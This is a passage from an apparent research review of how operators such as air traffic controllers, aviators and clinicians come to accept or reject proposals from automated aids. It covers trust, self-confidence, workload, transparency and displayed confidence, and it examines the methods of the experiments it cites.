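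Patton cites three studies in which trust did mediate the effect of reliability. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) reported more mixed results. Eighty-eight people performed a flight task while responding to a signalling system that was 60 or 90 percent reliable. As in similar experiments, false alarms reduced compliance and misses reduced reliance. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms, but the evidence favoured no mediation for misses. Some components of trust mediated effects only among participants who faced a high risk.

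Chancey and Handley propose that trust influences whether operators depend on a system only when they clearly have a choice and risk something by depending on it. A controller deciding whether to accept a proposed turn meets both conditions. Trust might therefore matter more in a control room than in experiments where a wrong decision has no consequences for participants.

In mediation studies, experimenters vary the aid's reliability but only observe trust, so trust may not be what causes acceptance. A controller who can see that a proposal is sound may accept it for that reason and later give the aid a higher rating. Patton describes one experiment that avoids part of this problem because it varied what participants believed about the aid's reliability and left the actual reliability alone. Trust and dependence still changed together. Since the proposals had not improved, the change in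 belief is the most likely reason for the change in behaviour.

On the evidence of these tests, a manager can learn very little from controllers' general trust ratings about which controllers will accept the most proposals. A controller's acceptance could still change if their confidence did, and the experiments on reliability suggest that acceptance would move in the same direction as confidence, though by less.

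### Trust minus self-confidence

People sometimes follow advice from a system they consider unreliable. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but followed its advice on 61 percent of the final trials. People may follow an adviser they consider unreliable if they have even less confidence in their own ability.

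Lee and Moray put this comparison at the centre of a theory in 1994, in an article with the same title as Lee's dissertation. They proposed that operators choose automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the task by hand:

preference for the aid = trust in the aid − self-confidence

An experienced controller who rates the aid 8 and their own ability 9 has a score of −1 and will tend to work without it. A newcomer who rates the aid 5 and their own ability 3 has a score of +2 and will tend to use it, despite trusting it less. Raising the experienced controller's trust to 8.5 would still leave the score below zero, so the increase might not visibly change what the controller does.

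Patton tested the theory in three experiments. In the first, about 150 undergraduates ran a simulated warehouse, sending off trucks as they filled up while matching codes on packages. An aid that was right 86 percent of the time flashed a message to signal that a truck was ready. After working with and without the aid, participants chose whether to have it on for the next block. They made this choice once with easy codes and once with difficult ones.

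People who never chose the aid trusted it less than the others did, but trust did not distinguish those who chose it once from those who chose it both times. Self-confidence did distinguish these two groups. It was highest among people who never chose the aid and lowest among those who chose it both times. The gap between self-confidence and trust followed the same pattern, although the difference between people who chose the aid once and those who chose it both times was borderline (p = .05).

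The second experiment asked 50 people recruited online to find a hostile ship among 5 to 20 others by watching how the ships moved. A machine-learning aid highlighted suspicious ships. Participants correctly identified 43 percent of the hostile ships and their behaviour with the aid and 26 percent without it. In each of the last eight trials, they could switch the aid on or off. Their use of it correlated at .25 with trust and .27 with trust minus self-confidence. Neither correlation was significant, and subtracting self-confidence barely improved the prediction, though Patton treats the results as support for the theory.

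The third experiment, with 86 people, used the same task with 2, 15 or 28 ships and provides the clearest results.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Trials with the aid on | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Across all trials, use of the aid correlated at .12 with trust, −.28 with self-confidence and .32 with trust minus self-confidence. The difference explained about 10 percent of the variation in use, while self-confidence alone explained nearly 8 percent and trust alone a little over 1 percent. Adding trust to self-confidence therefore explained only about two percentage points more. The number of ships does not fully account for the .32 correlation, which was still .31 when Patton looked only at trials with 15 ships. With two ships, it was close to zero.

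A difference score also has statistical drawbacks, which Patton acknowledges. Both ratings contain some error, and subtracting one from the other combines the errors. The subtraction also assumes that a point of trust counts as much as a point of self-confidence. Patton tried to avoid these problems by asking participants directly whether they or the automation were better at the task. The combined answers correlated with use at only .24, so the difference score predicted behaviour slightly better.

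Self-confidence is a poor indicator of who needs help. In the third experiment, it correlated only modestly with participants' performance without the aid (r = .34). In the second, people who did badly on their own were no more likely to switch the aid on than people who did well (r = .007). A controller who overestimates their ability could reject help that would improve their decisions, and trust in the aid might do little to prevent this.

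These experiments measured whether people switched an aid on, which is different from accepting its proposals. The conflict aid in a control room may display proposals even if the controller hasn't asked for them. Patton describes a 2019 study by Wiczorek and Meyer in which the aid was always present. In that study, trust influenced reliance but self-confidence did not.

The event-planning experiment by Colombatto and colleagues suggests that confidence predicts whether people ask for an AI's advice better than it predicts how much of that advice they use. Participants rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves before choosing whether to ask. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about five, while the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about five. Among people who had the advice, the same increase in either kind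 of confidence changed the similarity between their plan and the AI's text by only 0.02 or 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. More than half of the plans written after a request scored above 0.8, so most people who asked for advice seem to have copied much of it.

The theory also doesn't explain one result from the warehouse experiment. Participants who first did the task by hand chose the aid more often than those who started with it, although the average gap between trust and self-confidence was almost the same in both groups. Patton suggests that people who had struggled without the aid could see more clearly how much it helped. If controllers respond the same way, a training course that begins without the aid could increase their use of it without changing their survey answers.

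### Workload and difficulty

A controller with two aircraft in the sector can work out a turn and compare it with the proposal, but with fifteen, the same controller may accept the proposal because there is no time to check it. Patton cites four studies in which people depended more on always-present automation as their tasks became harder, and two that found the opposite.

Operators seem to use an aid more when the task it helps with gets harder, but not when another task does. In the warehouse experiment, difficult package codes lowered performance on both tasks and raised reported workload, but participants were no more likely to switch on the aid, which helped only with the trucks. Their self-confidence about the trucks did not fall either. In the two ship experiments, the aid helped with the task that became harder, and people used it more. In one experiment, they used it in 63 percent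 of trials with 20 ships, compared with 52 percent with five. In the other, they used it in 78 percent of trials with 15 ships, compared with 45 percent with two. A controller might similarly turn to a conflict aid when conflicts become more complicated, but not when the extra work comes from radio calls.

Believing that a task is difficult may be enough to make people agree with automation more often. Patton describes an experiment in which researchers told participants that some trials would be hard, regardless of their actual difficulty, and participants agreed with the automation more on those trials. Patton tried to produce a similar effect by having people start with either 2 or 28 ships before they saw 15. Both groups found 15 ships about equally difficult, so the experiment could not test whether believing a task is difficult affects agreement.

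*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) compared trust and workload directly in 17 US Army aviators, who had nearly 2,200 flight hours on average. Each aviator completed four five-minute simulator trials that involved tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation whenever they liked, and the simulator also prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two.

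The aviators completed one questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation and filled in the Jian scale after every trial. Neither score predicted whether they turned automation on without being prompted, whether they followed a prompt, or how long they left the automation running. Workload did predict whether they followed prompts. On the simulator's sliding scale, it averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not.

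The type of task predicted whether operators switched automation on unprompted. Out of 68 opportunities per task, they automated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. The first two tasks need continual adjustment, so automating them probably saves the most effort.

The automation's reliability made no significant difference to how much the aviators used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both levels of reliability good enough. That would be sensible if even imperfect automation freed them to do other things, and their scores did improve as they used it more.

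With only 17 people, however, the study could reliably detect only a strong correlation across individuals, roughly .6 or higher. Its failure to find an effect of trust is therefore compatible with both the weak relationship in Patton's review and a moderately strong one. The automation also took over whole tasks, so an aviator who let it track a target for several minutes was making a different decision from a controller who accepts one turn.

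Workload can make acceptance a misleading sign of confidence. If controllers accept more proposals after a control centre merges two sectors, they may be doing so because they are busier, not because they trust the aid more. In one study that Patton reviewed, participants looked less at the automated task as their workload rose, even though their trust in the automation fell.

### Confidence that follows the decision

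*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found that more confident participants accepted fewer of an AI system's suggestions. In a hospital, 12 ward managers or assistant managers and four registered nurses looked at a monthly shift plan for a ward of 22 fictitious nurses. A learned model forecast how many staff each shift would need, and a rule-based program used the forecasts to suggest changes, such as giving a nurse the day off when a shift had too many people.

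Each participant saw six suggestions with explanations and six without, and accepted or declined each one. On average, they accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions in each set. After each set, they rated their confidence in their decisions on a seven-point scale. Higher confidence was associated with fewer accepted suggestions (p = .023). This association looked stronger without explanations, but the difference was not significant.

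One explanation, from Lee and Moray's theory, is that people who were sure of their own judgement saw less need for the system's. But participants rated their confidence after making their choices, so the choices may have affected their confidence. For example, a manager who declines a change because a particular nurse cannot work that day has a definite reason and may feel sure, while one who accepts a change because it seems plausible may wonder what they have overlooked.

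Experience could also have produced both results. The managers rated their scheduling experience 4.8 out of 5 on average, and the registered nurses 2.5. Experienced schedulers might be both more confident and better at spotting impractical suggestions, without either causing the other. With 16 people, it would be hard to separate these explanations even if the researchers had collected the confidence ratings earlier. Those ratings also measured confidence in the decisions, not trust in the system or general belief in one's own ability. The result is therefore only weak evidence that confident operators reject advice, but it is a reason to ask operators about their confidence before they see a proposal.

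Colombatto and colleagues have better evidence that confidence changes after a decision. In their first experiment, people who declined the AI's advice became more confident in themselves by the end of the task, and those who asked for it became more confident in the AI. Because people chose whether to take advice, the two groups may have differed from the start. The second experiment therefore randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not while planning the second and third of four events. Those who received it were more confident in the AI afterwards.

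This comparison is imperfect because people without advice had to rate the AI by imagining they had used it. The increase was also specific to the events in question, since the two groups' confidence in the AI did not differ significantly by the last event, which everyone planned alone. The paper also concludes that receiving advice raised people's self-confidence, but that claim is weaker. It rests on a small difference in how closely ratings before and after the task matched, and the groups showed no overall difference in self-confidence afterwards (p = .999).

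The researchers had removed three important steps from each piece of the AI's advice. People who received the advice included 18 percent of these steps in their plans, compared with 25 percent among people who planned unaided. Recipients' confidence in the AI was unrelated to how many of the steps they included, so their extra confidence was not a sign that they had checked its work.

If using advice can raise people's confidence in its source, trust ratings collected after a task partly reflect how much people used the system. This could explain some of the correlation in Patton's review, much as Sheridan suggested, so even .15 may overstate how much operators' confidence leads them to accept proposals.

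## Does transparency help operators accept the right proposals?

On average, people make fewer errors with an automated aid when it shows them more of what it is doing and why. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, combined experiments that introduced or increased this information. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, lists the meta-analysis's effect sizes, apparently in standard deviations.

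| Effect of more transparency on | All tasks | Routine use | Recovery when the aid fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the aid | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

A fall of 0.99 standard deviations is large. If error rates follow a bell curve, the average person with more transparency makes fewer errors than about 84 percent of people with less. The results for failures are less reassuring, because that is where dependence rose the most and errors fell the least. We can't tell from a single figure for dependence whether people followed a failing aid more readily or sensibly went on using it once the failure was over.

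The average also covers different kinds of transparency, including raw data, statements of the aid's confidence and instructions about how its algorithm works, so a benefit from one kind could hide the failure of another. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi) combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The two meta-analyses are compatible if transparency helps a lot in some tasks and very little in others.

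Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments without pooling their results. Participants responded to proposals in six of them, supervised a system and stepped in when necessary in five, and only watched in the other six. Transparency helped most clearly in the first two groups. In three of the six experiments with proposals, it made decisions more accurate, and in at least one, people accepted more right proposals and rejected more wrong ones. Transparency increased mental workload in only two of the 17 experiments.

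Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, reviewed five studies and found that people generally performed better when they could see an agent's reasoning, but some performed worse when the display added still more information. Where the information appears may matter too. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports three experiments in a nuclear power plant simulator. Operators responded faster to faults when the display showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, but separate screens about an agent that ran the whole plant brought no clear benefit.

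### Reasons that people can check

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have counted right and wrong proposals separately in a series of experiments on managing uncrewed vehicles. Participants choose which of two vehicles to send on a search mission. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and the mission determines how much each score matters. Rain, traffic and other conditions along a vehicle's route change its scores. An aid recommends one vehicle, and the participant either agrees or picks the other.

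With low transparency, the display shows only how much weight the aid gave to each score. With high transparency, it also shows bar charts of the scores and symbols for the conditions the aid took into account. Suppose vehicle 1 would normally take 20 minutes but will take 28 in the rain, while vehicle 2 will take 25. If the aid doesn't account for the rain, it may recommend vehicle 1. The chart then shows 20 minutes with no rain symbol, but the map shows rain on the route, so the participant can find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

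Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions each, half with low and half with high transparency. The aid was right 75 percent of the time.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Correct decisions per 100 proposals | 82.5 | 86.5 |

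Accepting every proposal would have produced the correct decision 75 percent of the time. Participants had chosen the right vehicle in about 83 percent of practice missions without the aid, so the aid seems to have added little until they could see how it worked. This comparison is rough because participants were still learning the task during practice.

Nearly all of the improvement came from accepting more right proposals. Researchers usually describe such results with two measures from signal detection theory. If H is the share of right proposals that a person accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, then:

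sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, with 50 percent at zero. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling right proposals from wrong ones, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to accept. The percentages in the table give a d′ of 1.66 and a c of −0.25 for low transparency, and a d′ of 1.95 and a c of −0.36 for high transparency. The published averages for d′ are slightly higher, at 1.81 and 2.15, because the researchers calculated d′ for each participant and then averaged the results.

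Participants therefore became better at judging proposals and also more inclined to agree with them. If only the inclination had changed, they would have accepted about 88 percent of right proposals and 32 percent of wrong ones. They actually accepted 91 percent of right proposals and 27 percent of wrong ones. For wrong proposals, better judgement offset the extra inclination to agree, so participants accepted them as often as before.

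*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments and found the same pattern. With high transparency, participants accepted more right proposals, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. They did not reject significantly more wrong proposals, and their bias towards agreeing grew. All six experiments came from one research group and used almost the same task, so their similar results are only weak evidence about other kinds of work.

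High transparency can also lead operators to check an aid's advice less. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* that participants verified the advice less often when transparency was high, and that their decisions were no more accurate. An earlier experiment by the Western Australian group compared aids that were right 65 and 90 percent of the time. High transparency helped people reject the errors of the 65 percent aid but not those of the 90 percent aid. A control centre would presumably install only a highly reliable aid, so transparency might do little to help its controllers reject the aid's errors.

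Fuller displays had no significant overall effect in MAHALO, where every proposal was safe. The vehicle task, by contrast, has only one correct choice, and the charts help people identify it.

### Information without a recommendation

Critics argue that people would study the evidence more carefully if the system made no recommendations. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), with 142 students doing the same vehicle task. One group received no additional information, another saw the scores the system had calculated for each vehicle, and the third also saw how it had calculated them. Everyone completed 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5 percent of the time, and 60 without.

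Recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 85 to 89 percent. Additional information significantly improved participants' choices only when they also had a recommendation. Participants with both chose correctly 91 percent of the time.

The effect of transparency did not differ significantly between the conditions with and without a recommendation (p = .28), so the experiment does not establish that transparency helps only when it accompanies a recommendation. The experiment does count against the researchers' original prediction that information would help more when the system made no recommendation.

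Participants may have looked at the information a little more carefully without a recommendation. After each mission, they judged whether the system's information was accurate, and they were right 94 percent of the time without recommendations and 93 percent with them. The difference was statistically significant but would rarely matter in practice. Recommendations might have a larger effect at work, where people aren't asked about the quality of the information after every decision and so have less reason to check it.

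How the display presented the information had a larger effect.

| | No additional information | Final scores only | Scores and how the system calculated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct decision | 14.2 seconds | 19.9 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
| Workload out of 100 | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |
| Trust out of 5 | Not compared | 2.14 | 2.57 |

Participants who saw the most information decided faster than those who saw only the final scores, probably because they can spot a missing rain symbol at a glance, while a final score is hard to check without redoing the calculation. Similarly, a controller can't easily check a conflict aid that displays only "predicted separation 7.1 miles", but if the aid also shows the speed it assumed for aircraft B, the controller can compare that speed with the radar.

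### Explaining the aid before the task

Operators can receive some of the explanation before the task, as EASA suggests for decisions made in seconds. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens distinguishes transparency before use, such as training in how a system works and when it could fail, from transparency during use, such as displayed confidence or raw data.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied both kinds with a simulated ship-navigation aid called Caskade. Another ship approaches from the right, and the participant must avoid a collision. Under the rules of the sea, the participant's ship should give way and pass behind the other, which usually means turning right. Caskade sometimes recommends turning left instead. It gives each direction up to one penalty point for how close the ships would pass, one for the detour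 and one for breaking the rules, and recommends the direction with the lower total:

penalty = closeness + detour + rule-breaking

Suppose a right turn scores 0.9 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.5 and a left turn scores 0.1 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.3. Caskade would recommend the left turn, which has the lower score. Someone who believes that Caskade ignores the rules might dismiss this advice as a mistake, but someone who knows that it has already penalised the left turn for breaking them can infer that the left turn must be much safer or shorter.

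In the first experiment, 72 psychology students learned beforehand which three factors Caskade considered. They worked through 40 scenarios, 32 of which required a turn. Caskade recommended the wrong direction in four of these. Its advice appeared 16 seconds into each scenario, and participants had eight seconds to act on it. When its advice was correct, they accepted 82 percent of the right turns it recommended and 61 percent of the left turns. In an earlier experiment with a version that did not consider the rules, participants had accepted 48 percent of the left turns.

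Pharmer and colleagues attribute the rise from 48 to 61 percent to the explanation, but the comparison is weak. The two experiments had different participants, who were not randomly assigned to receive the explanation. The algorithm and the scoring had also changed to take the rules into account, so participants may have accepted more left turns because the left turns were better. Elsewhere, the paper gives the earlier acceptance rate for left turns as 63 percent. If that is the comparable figure, there was no rise. A better test would give the same aid to two randomly assigned groups and tell only one about the rules.

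Participants accepted 68 percent of wrong proposals, compared with 85 percent in the earlier experiment. If the comparison holds, the explanation helped them accept good advice and refuse bad advice. Even so, they accepted wrong proposals almost as often as right ones (72 percent), so they could hardly tell the two apart. The paper first concludes that the explanation made navigation safer and later that it did not, so its effect on safety is also unclear.

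Trust and acceptance correlated at .45, so differences in trust explained about 20 percent of the differences in acceptance. The average correlation in Patton's review was much lower, at about .15. Participants rated their trust after the task, in a questionnaire that also asked whether they had followed the advice, so the ratings may partly reflect what they remembered doing.

### Displaying the aid's confidence

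In the second ship experiment, 56 other students received much the same explanation beforehand, and half of them also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation. Caskade proposed 32 turns, of which 24 were right and eight were wrong.

| | Confidence displayed | No confidence displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns accepted | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Wrong turns accepted | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 21.4 of 32 (67%) | 21.8 of 32 (68%) |

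Overall, participants accepted 75.3 percent of proposals when confidence was displayed and 72.2 percent when it was not. These figures seem to include eight further proposals to stay on course. The difference in overall acceptance and those in the first two rows of the table were not statistically significant. Participants rated their trust slightly lower on average with displayed confidence, at 7.2 out of 10 compared with 8.1, but this could also be chance. Trust and acceptance correlated more strongly in both groups (.59 and .67) than in the first experiment.

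The experiment was too small to rule out harm. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on acceptance of wrong turns runs from about eight percentage points fewer to 26 points more. Participants in both groups would have made more correct decisions by accepting every proposal, which would have been correct 24 times out of 32, or 75 percent, but would have meant accepting all eight wrong turns.

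When participants accepted Caskade's wrong turns, the ships passed more than twice as far apart as when participants rejected them. These turns were supposed to be the worse choice when safety, detour and rules were considered together, but this result suggests that rejecting them often made a collision more likely. The paper does not explain this, so it is hard to know how bad the turns were. The number of correct decisions is therefore a better guide to how well participants judged the advice than to how safely they steered.

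The displayed figures also gave a poor picture of Caskade's reliability.

| Difficulty of the scenario | Displayed confidence | Turns that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| Difficult | 65–69% | 7 of 12 (58%) |

A participant would probably see little difference between 69 and 75 percent, but the group of turns marked 69 percent was wrong nearly half the time and the group marked 75 percent was never wrong. Even the difficult turns were right more often than not, so someone with no other information should have accepted every turn. The figures could therefore help only by showing when to look more carefully. Participants accepted fewer turns as the scenarios became harder (81 percent of the easy ones, 73 percent of the moderate and 64 percent of the difficult), but the confidence display made no measurable difference to their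 decisions.

Accurate confidence labels made little difference to participants' decisions in the vehicle task. Tatasciore and colleagues labelled recommendations "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" for 67 of the 131 participants. They explained that the labels meant 90 and 60 percent confidence, and the recommendations were right exactly that often. Participants with the labels accepted 89 percent of right recommendations and rejected 72 percent of wrong ones, compared with 88 and 73 percent for those without labels.

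Participants did pay attention to the labels.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 74% | 64% |

The labels changed how readily people agreed, but not how well they could tell right proposals from wrong ones. People accepted more of both when the rating was high and fewer of both when it was low. The researchers had hoped that a low rating would also prompt people to check the bar charts at the right moments, so that the two kinds of transparency would work better together, but they found no such benefit.

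Earlier results on displayed confidence are mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots responded to ice forming on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence showed less automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them always disagreed with the aid when its confidence was low, and so rejected some good advice. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people judged whether images contained more blue or orange dots. Showing them the aid's confidence as a rating, odds or a percentage did not improve their use of the aid. Graded alarms, such as "potentially too high" followed by "too high", have had better results.

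Displayed confidence indicates how often similar proposals are right. If a conflict-resolution aid shows "60 percent" next to a proposed 15-degree turn, the air traffic controller learns that four in ten such proposals are wrong, but not whether this is one of them. The figure is useful only if the controller has the time and information to check this turn.

### Letting operators choose, and deciding under time pressure

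Operators might use detailed information better if they choose to see it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, using an aid that was right 80 percent of the time. Each participant worked under three conditions: low transparency, high transparency and a choice between the two.

When participants could choose, they selected high transparency in only 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second, although it caused no delay and added little clutter. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never selected it and 12 always did. In the first experiment, participants tended to select it for missions they found harder, which they rated 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. They were no more likely to select it when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

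Letting participants choose the level of transparency did not make them more accurate than either fixed level. In the first experiment, they accepted 88 percent of right proposals with low transparency, 92 percent with high transparency and 91 percent when they could choose. The display did not significantly affect how many wrong proposals they rejected. Participants reported more workload when they had to choose. In the second experiment, choosing did not raise workload, and participants trusted the aid slightly more when they could choose than when they had only low transparency.

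EASA wants users to be able to ask for further explanation. These experiments give little reason to expect that this would improve decisions, but an optional display could still be worthwhile. Experienced controllers in the heatmap experiment worried about clutter on the radar screen, which was mostly not a problem in the vehicle task. If an optional display keeps the radar picture clear without reducing accuracy, a control centre may reasonably prefer it.

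Practice seems to matter more than choice. In the second experiment, participants saw the displays in different orders. The displays made no difference in the first 50 missions, but in the last 50, participants with high transparency accepted more right proposals and decided faster than those with low transparency. These comparisons involved only about 30 people per group, but they suggest that people need time to learn to use a detailed display, so an hour-long trial could miss its benefits.

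*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports an experiment in which participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to respond to a vehicle recommendation. With less time, they used the aid's advice less accurately and reported more workload. High transparency improved accuracy overall, but it did not reduce the harmful effects of the shorter deadline.

Even the shorter deadline was about twice as long as the time controllers typically took in Westin's simulation, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, correct decisions with high transparency took nearly 11 seconds on average. A controller who must decide in six seconds will probably have to rely on a short cue, such as a missing symbol or an obviously wrong speed, and on what they have already learned about the aid.

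Telling people to check more carefully does not seem to help either. In another vehicle experiment, *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, the system monitored whether participants' trust was appropriate and, when it was not, sent them a message to take their time and examine the display. The messages did not make their use of the advice more accurate or add to the benefits of transparency.

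### Keeping good proposals in use after an error

An operator who has just seen the aid fail may reject its next proposals even when they are right. The vehicle experiments offer some evidence that transparency can limit this reaction. The aid failed once in every four or five missions, and participants learned after each mission whether it had been right. With high transparency, they still accepted more than 90 percent of its right proposals. The earlier comparison of aids with different reliability also found that transparency made people less likely to reject good advice from the less reliable aid. These experiments did not compare acceptance immediately before and after an error, so they cannot show how quickly people recovered from one.

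Kraus and colleagues found that drivers' trust in a highly transparent automated car did not dip after a malfunction. In a meta-analysis, Sargent and colleagues likewise found that transparency affected trust and dependence more when an aid failed than in routine use. Wickens found that transparency made failures less harmful in 12 of 15 studies and more harmful in none. However, people may have noticed the failures and taken over, which is different from continuing to accept good proposals afterwards. Wickens also co-wrote the meta-analysis, and the two collections of studies probably overlap.

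A transparent display can also expose mistakes that do not matter. In a tenth of the missions where the aid recommended the right vehicle, Tatasciore and colleagues had it make a calculation error too small to change the recommendation. They did this to discourage participants from rejecting a proposal as soon as they saw any error. Controllers would also need to tell whether an error affects the proposal. If the conflict aid has aircraft B's speed wrong by five knots, the predicted separation of 7.1 miles will be off by less than half a mile, and the proposed turn is still safe. A display that recalculates the separation with the correct speed would let the controller keep a good proposal despite the mistake.

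Making the aid more reliable may help more than explaining its failures. Short asked 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another to decide whether schools should close because of snow, using forecasts that were 70 or 90 percent reliable, with or without the underlying data. Higher reliability increased trust, dependence and accuracy. Participants reported high trust whether or not they saw the data, and the experiments found only signs of a trend for transparency to help more when reliability was low.

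Wickens recommends letting people experience one of the remaining failures in training, so that they don't see their first one at work. This is meant to help them notice failures and respond well, but it could also keep them from rejecting good proposals. A controller who has watched the conflict aid mishandle a storm in the simulator, and knows why, gains a reason to doubt its proposals near storms but not in clear weather.

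## Do laboratory findings hold for professionals at work?

Most experiments that count right and wrong proposals separately have used students or people recruited online. The students who chose vehicles in Western Australia or steered ships with Caskade did not do these tasks for a living, and accepting bad advice endangered nobody. Studies of professionals are more realistic but small, such as those of 17 army aviators, 16 hospital schedulers and the 11 experienced controllers in Toulouse. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) set out to measure trust, workload and performance when grid operators use a neural network's recommendations, but they reported results from one participant in a pilot study.

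Medical studies are often larger, but few record what clinicians did with the advice. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found that researchers measured clinicians' performance with AI much more often than their attitudes toward it or their decisions to follow its advice. Only five studies measured all three.

### What could change at work

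Expertise could lead specialists to accept fewer wrong proposals, because they recognise more errors, but also fewer right ones, because they are surer of themselves. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their own. They disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments.

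| When clinician and AI disagreed | Otology professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 50 of 76 (66%) | 157 of 187 (84%) | 188 of 236 (80%) |
| Were right after refusing it | 11 of 26 (42%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

Clinicians who accepted the AI's diagnosis were right 96 percent of the time. The professors rejected it most often, and when they did, they were wrong more than half the time. Although 26 rejections are too few for a precise estimate, the professors showed no sign of choosing when to reject it any better than the senior residents did.

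Specialists may also seem to need AI's help less. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* asked participants who should use AI when examining the gullet for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Of the participants, 87.5 percent recommended it for inexperienced examiners, but only 56.3 percent for experts in the condition. In about 16 percent of decisions, participants were wrong even though the AI had given them correct guidance.

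Accountability could make operators more or less likely to accept an AI's proposals. Operators who have to answer for accidents have a reason to check proposals and refuse any they could not justify afterwards. But they may also expect less blame for an error if they were following an approved system. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, people who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. But explaining a decision to a researcher is less daunting than facing an accident inquiry, so the effect at work could be quite different.

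Operators who use an aid for a long time can learn where it fails, as British controllers have done with their conflict tools, and so refuse more of its wrong proposals. But if the aid rarely fails, they can also come to check it less. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

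Attitudes can change much faster. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, the share of clinicians open to using AI for complex reasoning rose from 91 to 99 percent after they tried it. This greater willingness to use the tool doesn't show how much of its advice they would accept after a year.

### Military cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared future army officers with civilians of similar age and education. In May 2025, they gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a task that 702 civilians from nine countries had done in 2022. The civilians were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

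Each participant identified ten aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser, either an AI or a human analyst, as extensively tested or as still in testing.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
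| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, adviser "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Accepted wrong AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |

Overall, cadets changed their answer 6.5 percent of the time and the public 11.6 percent, though the paper's summary tables give 14 and 23 percent. On either set of figures, cadets changed their answer a little over half as often as the public.

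Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as well tested, but whether it was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the instructions, but the description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, which was random in both cases. A supplier who exaggerates how well it has tested an aid could mislead operators in the same way.

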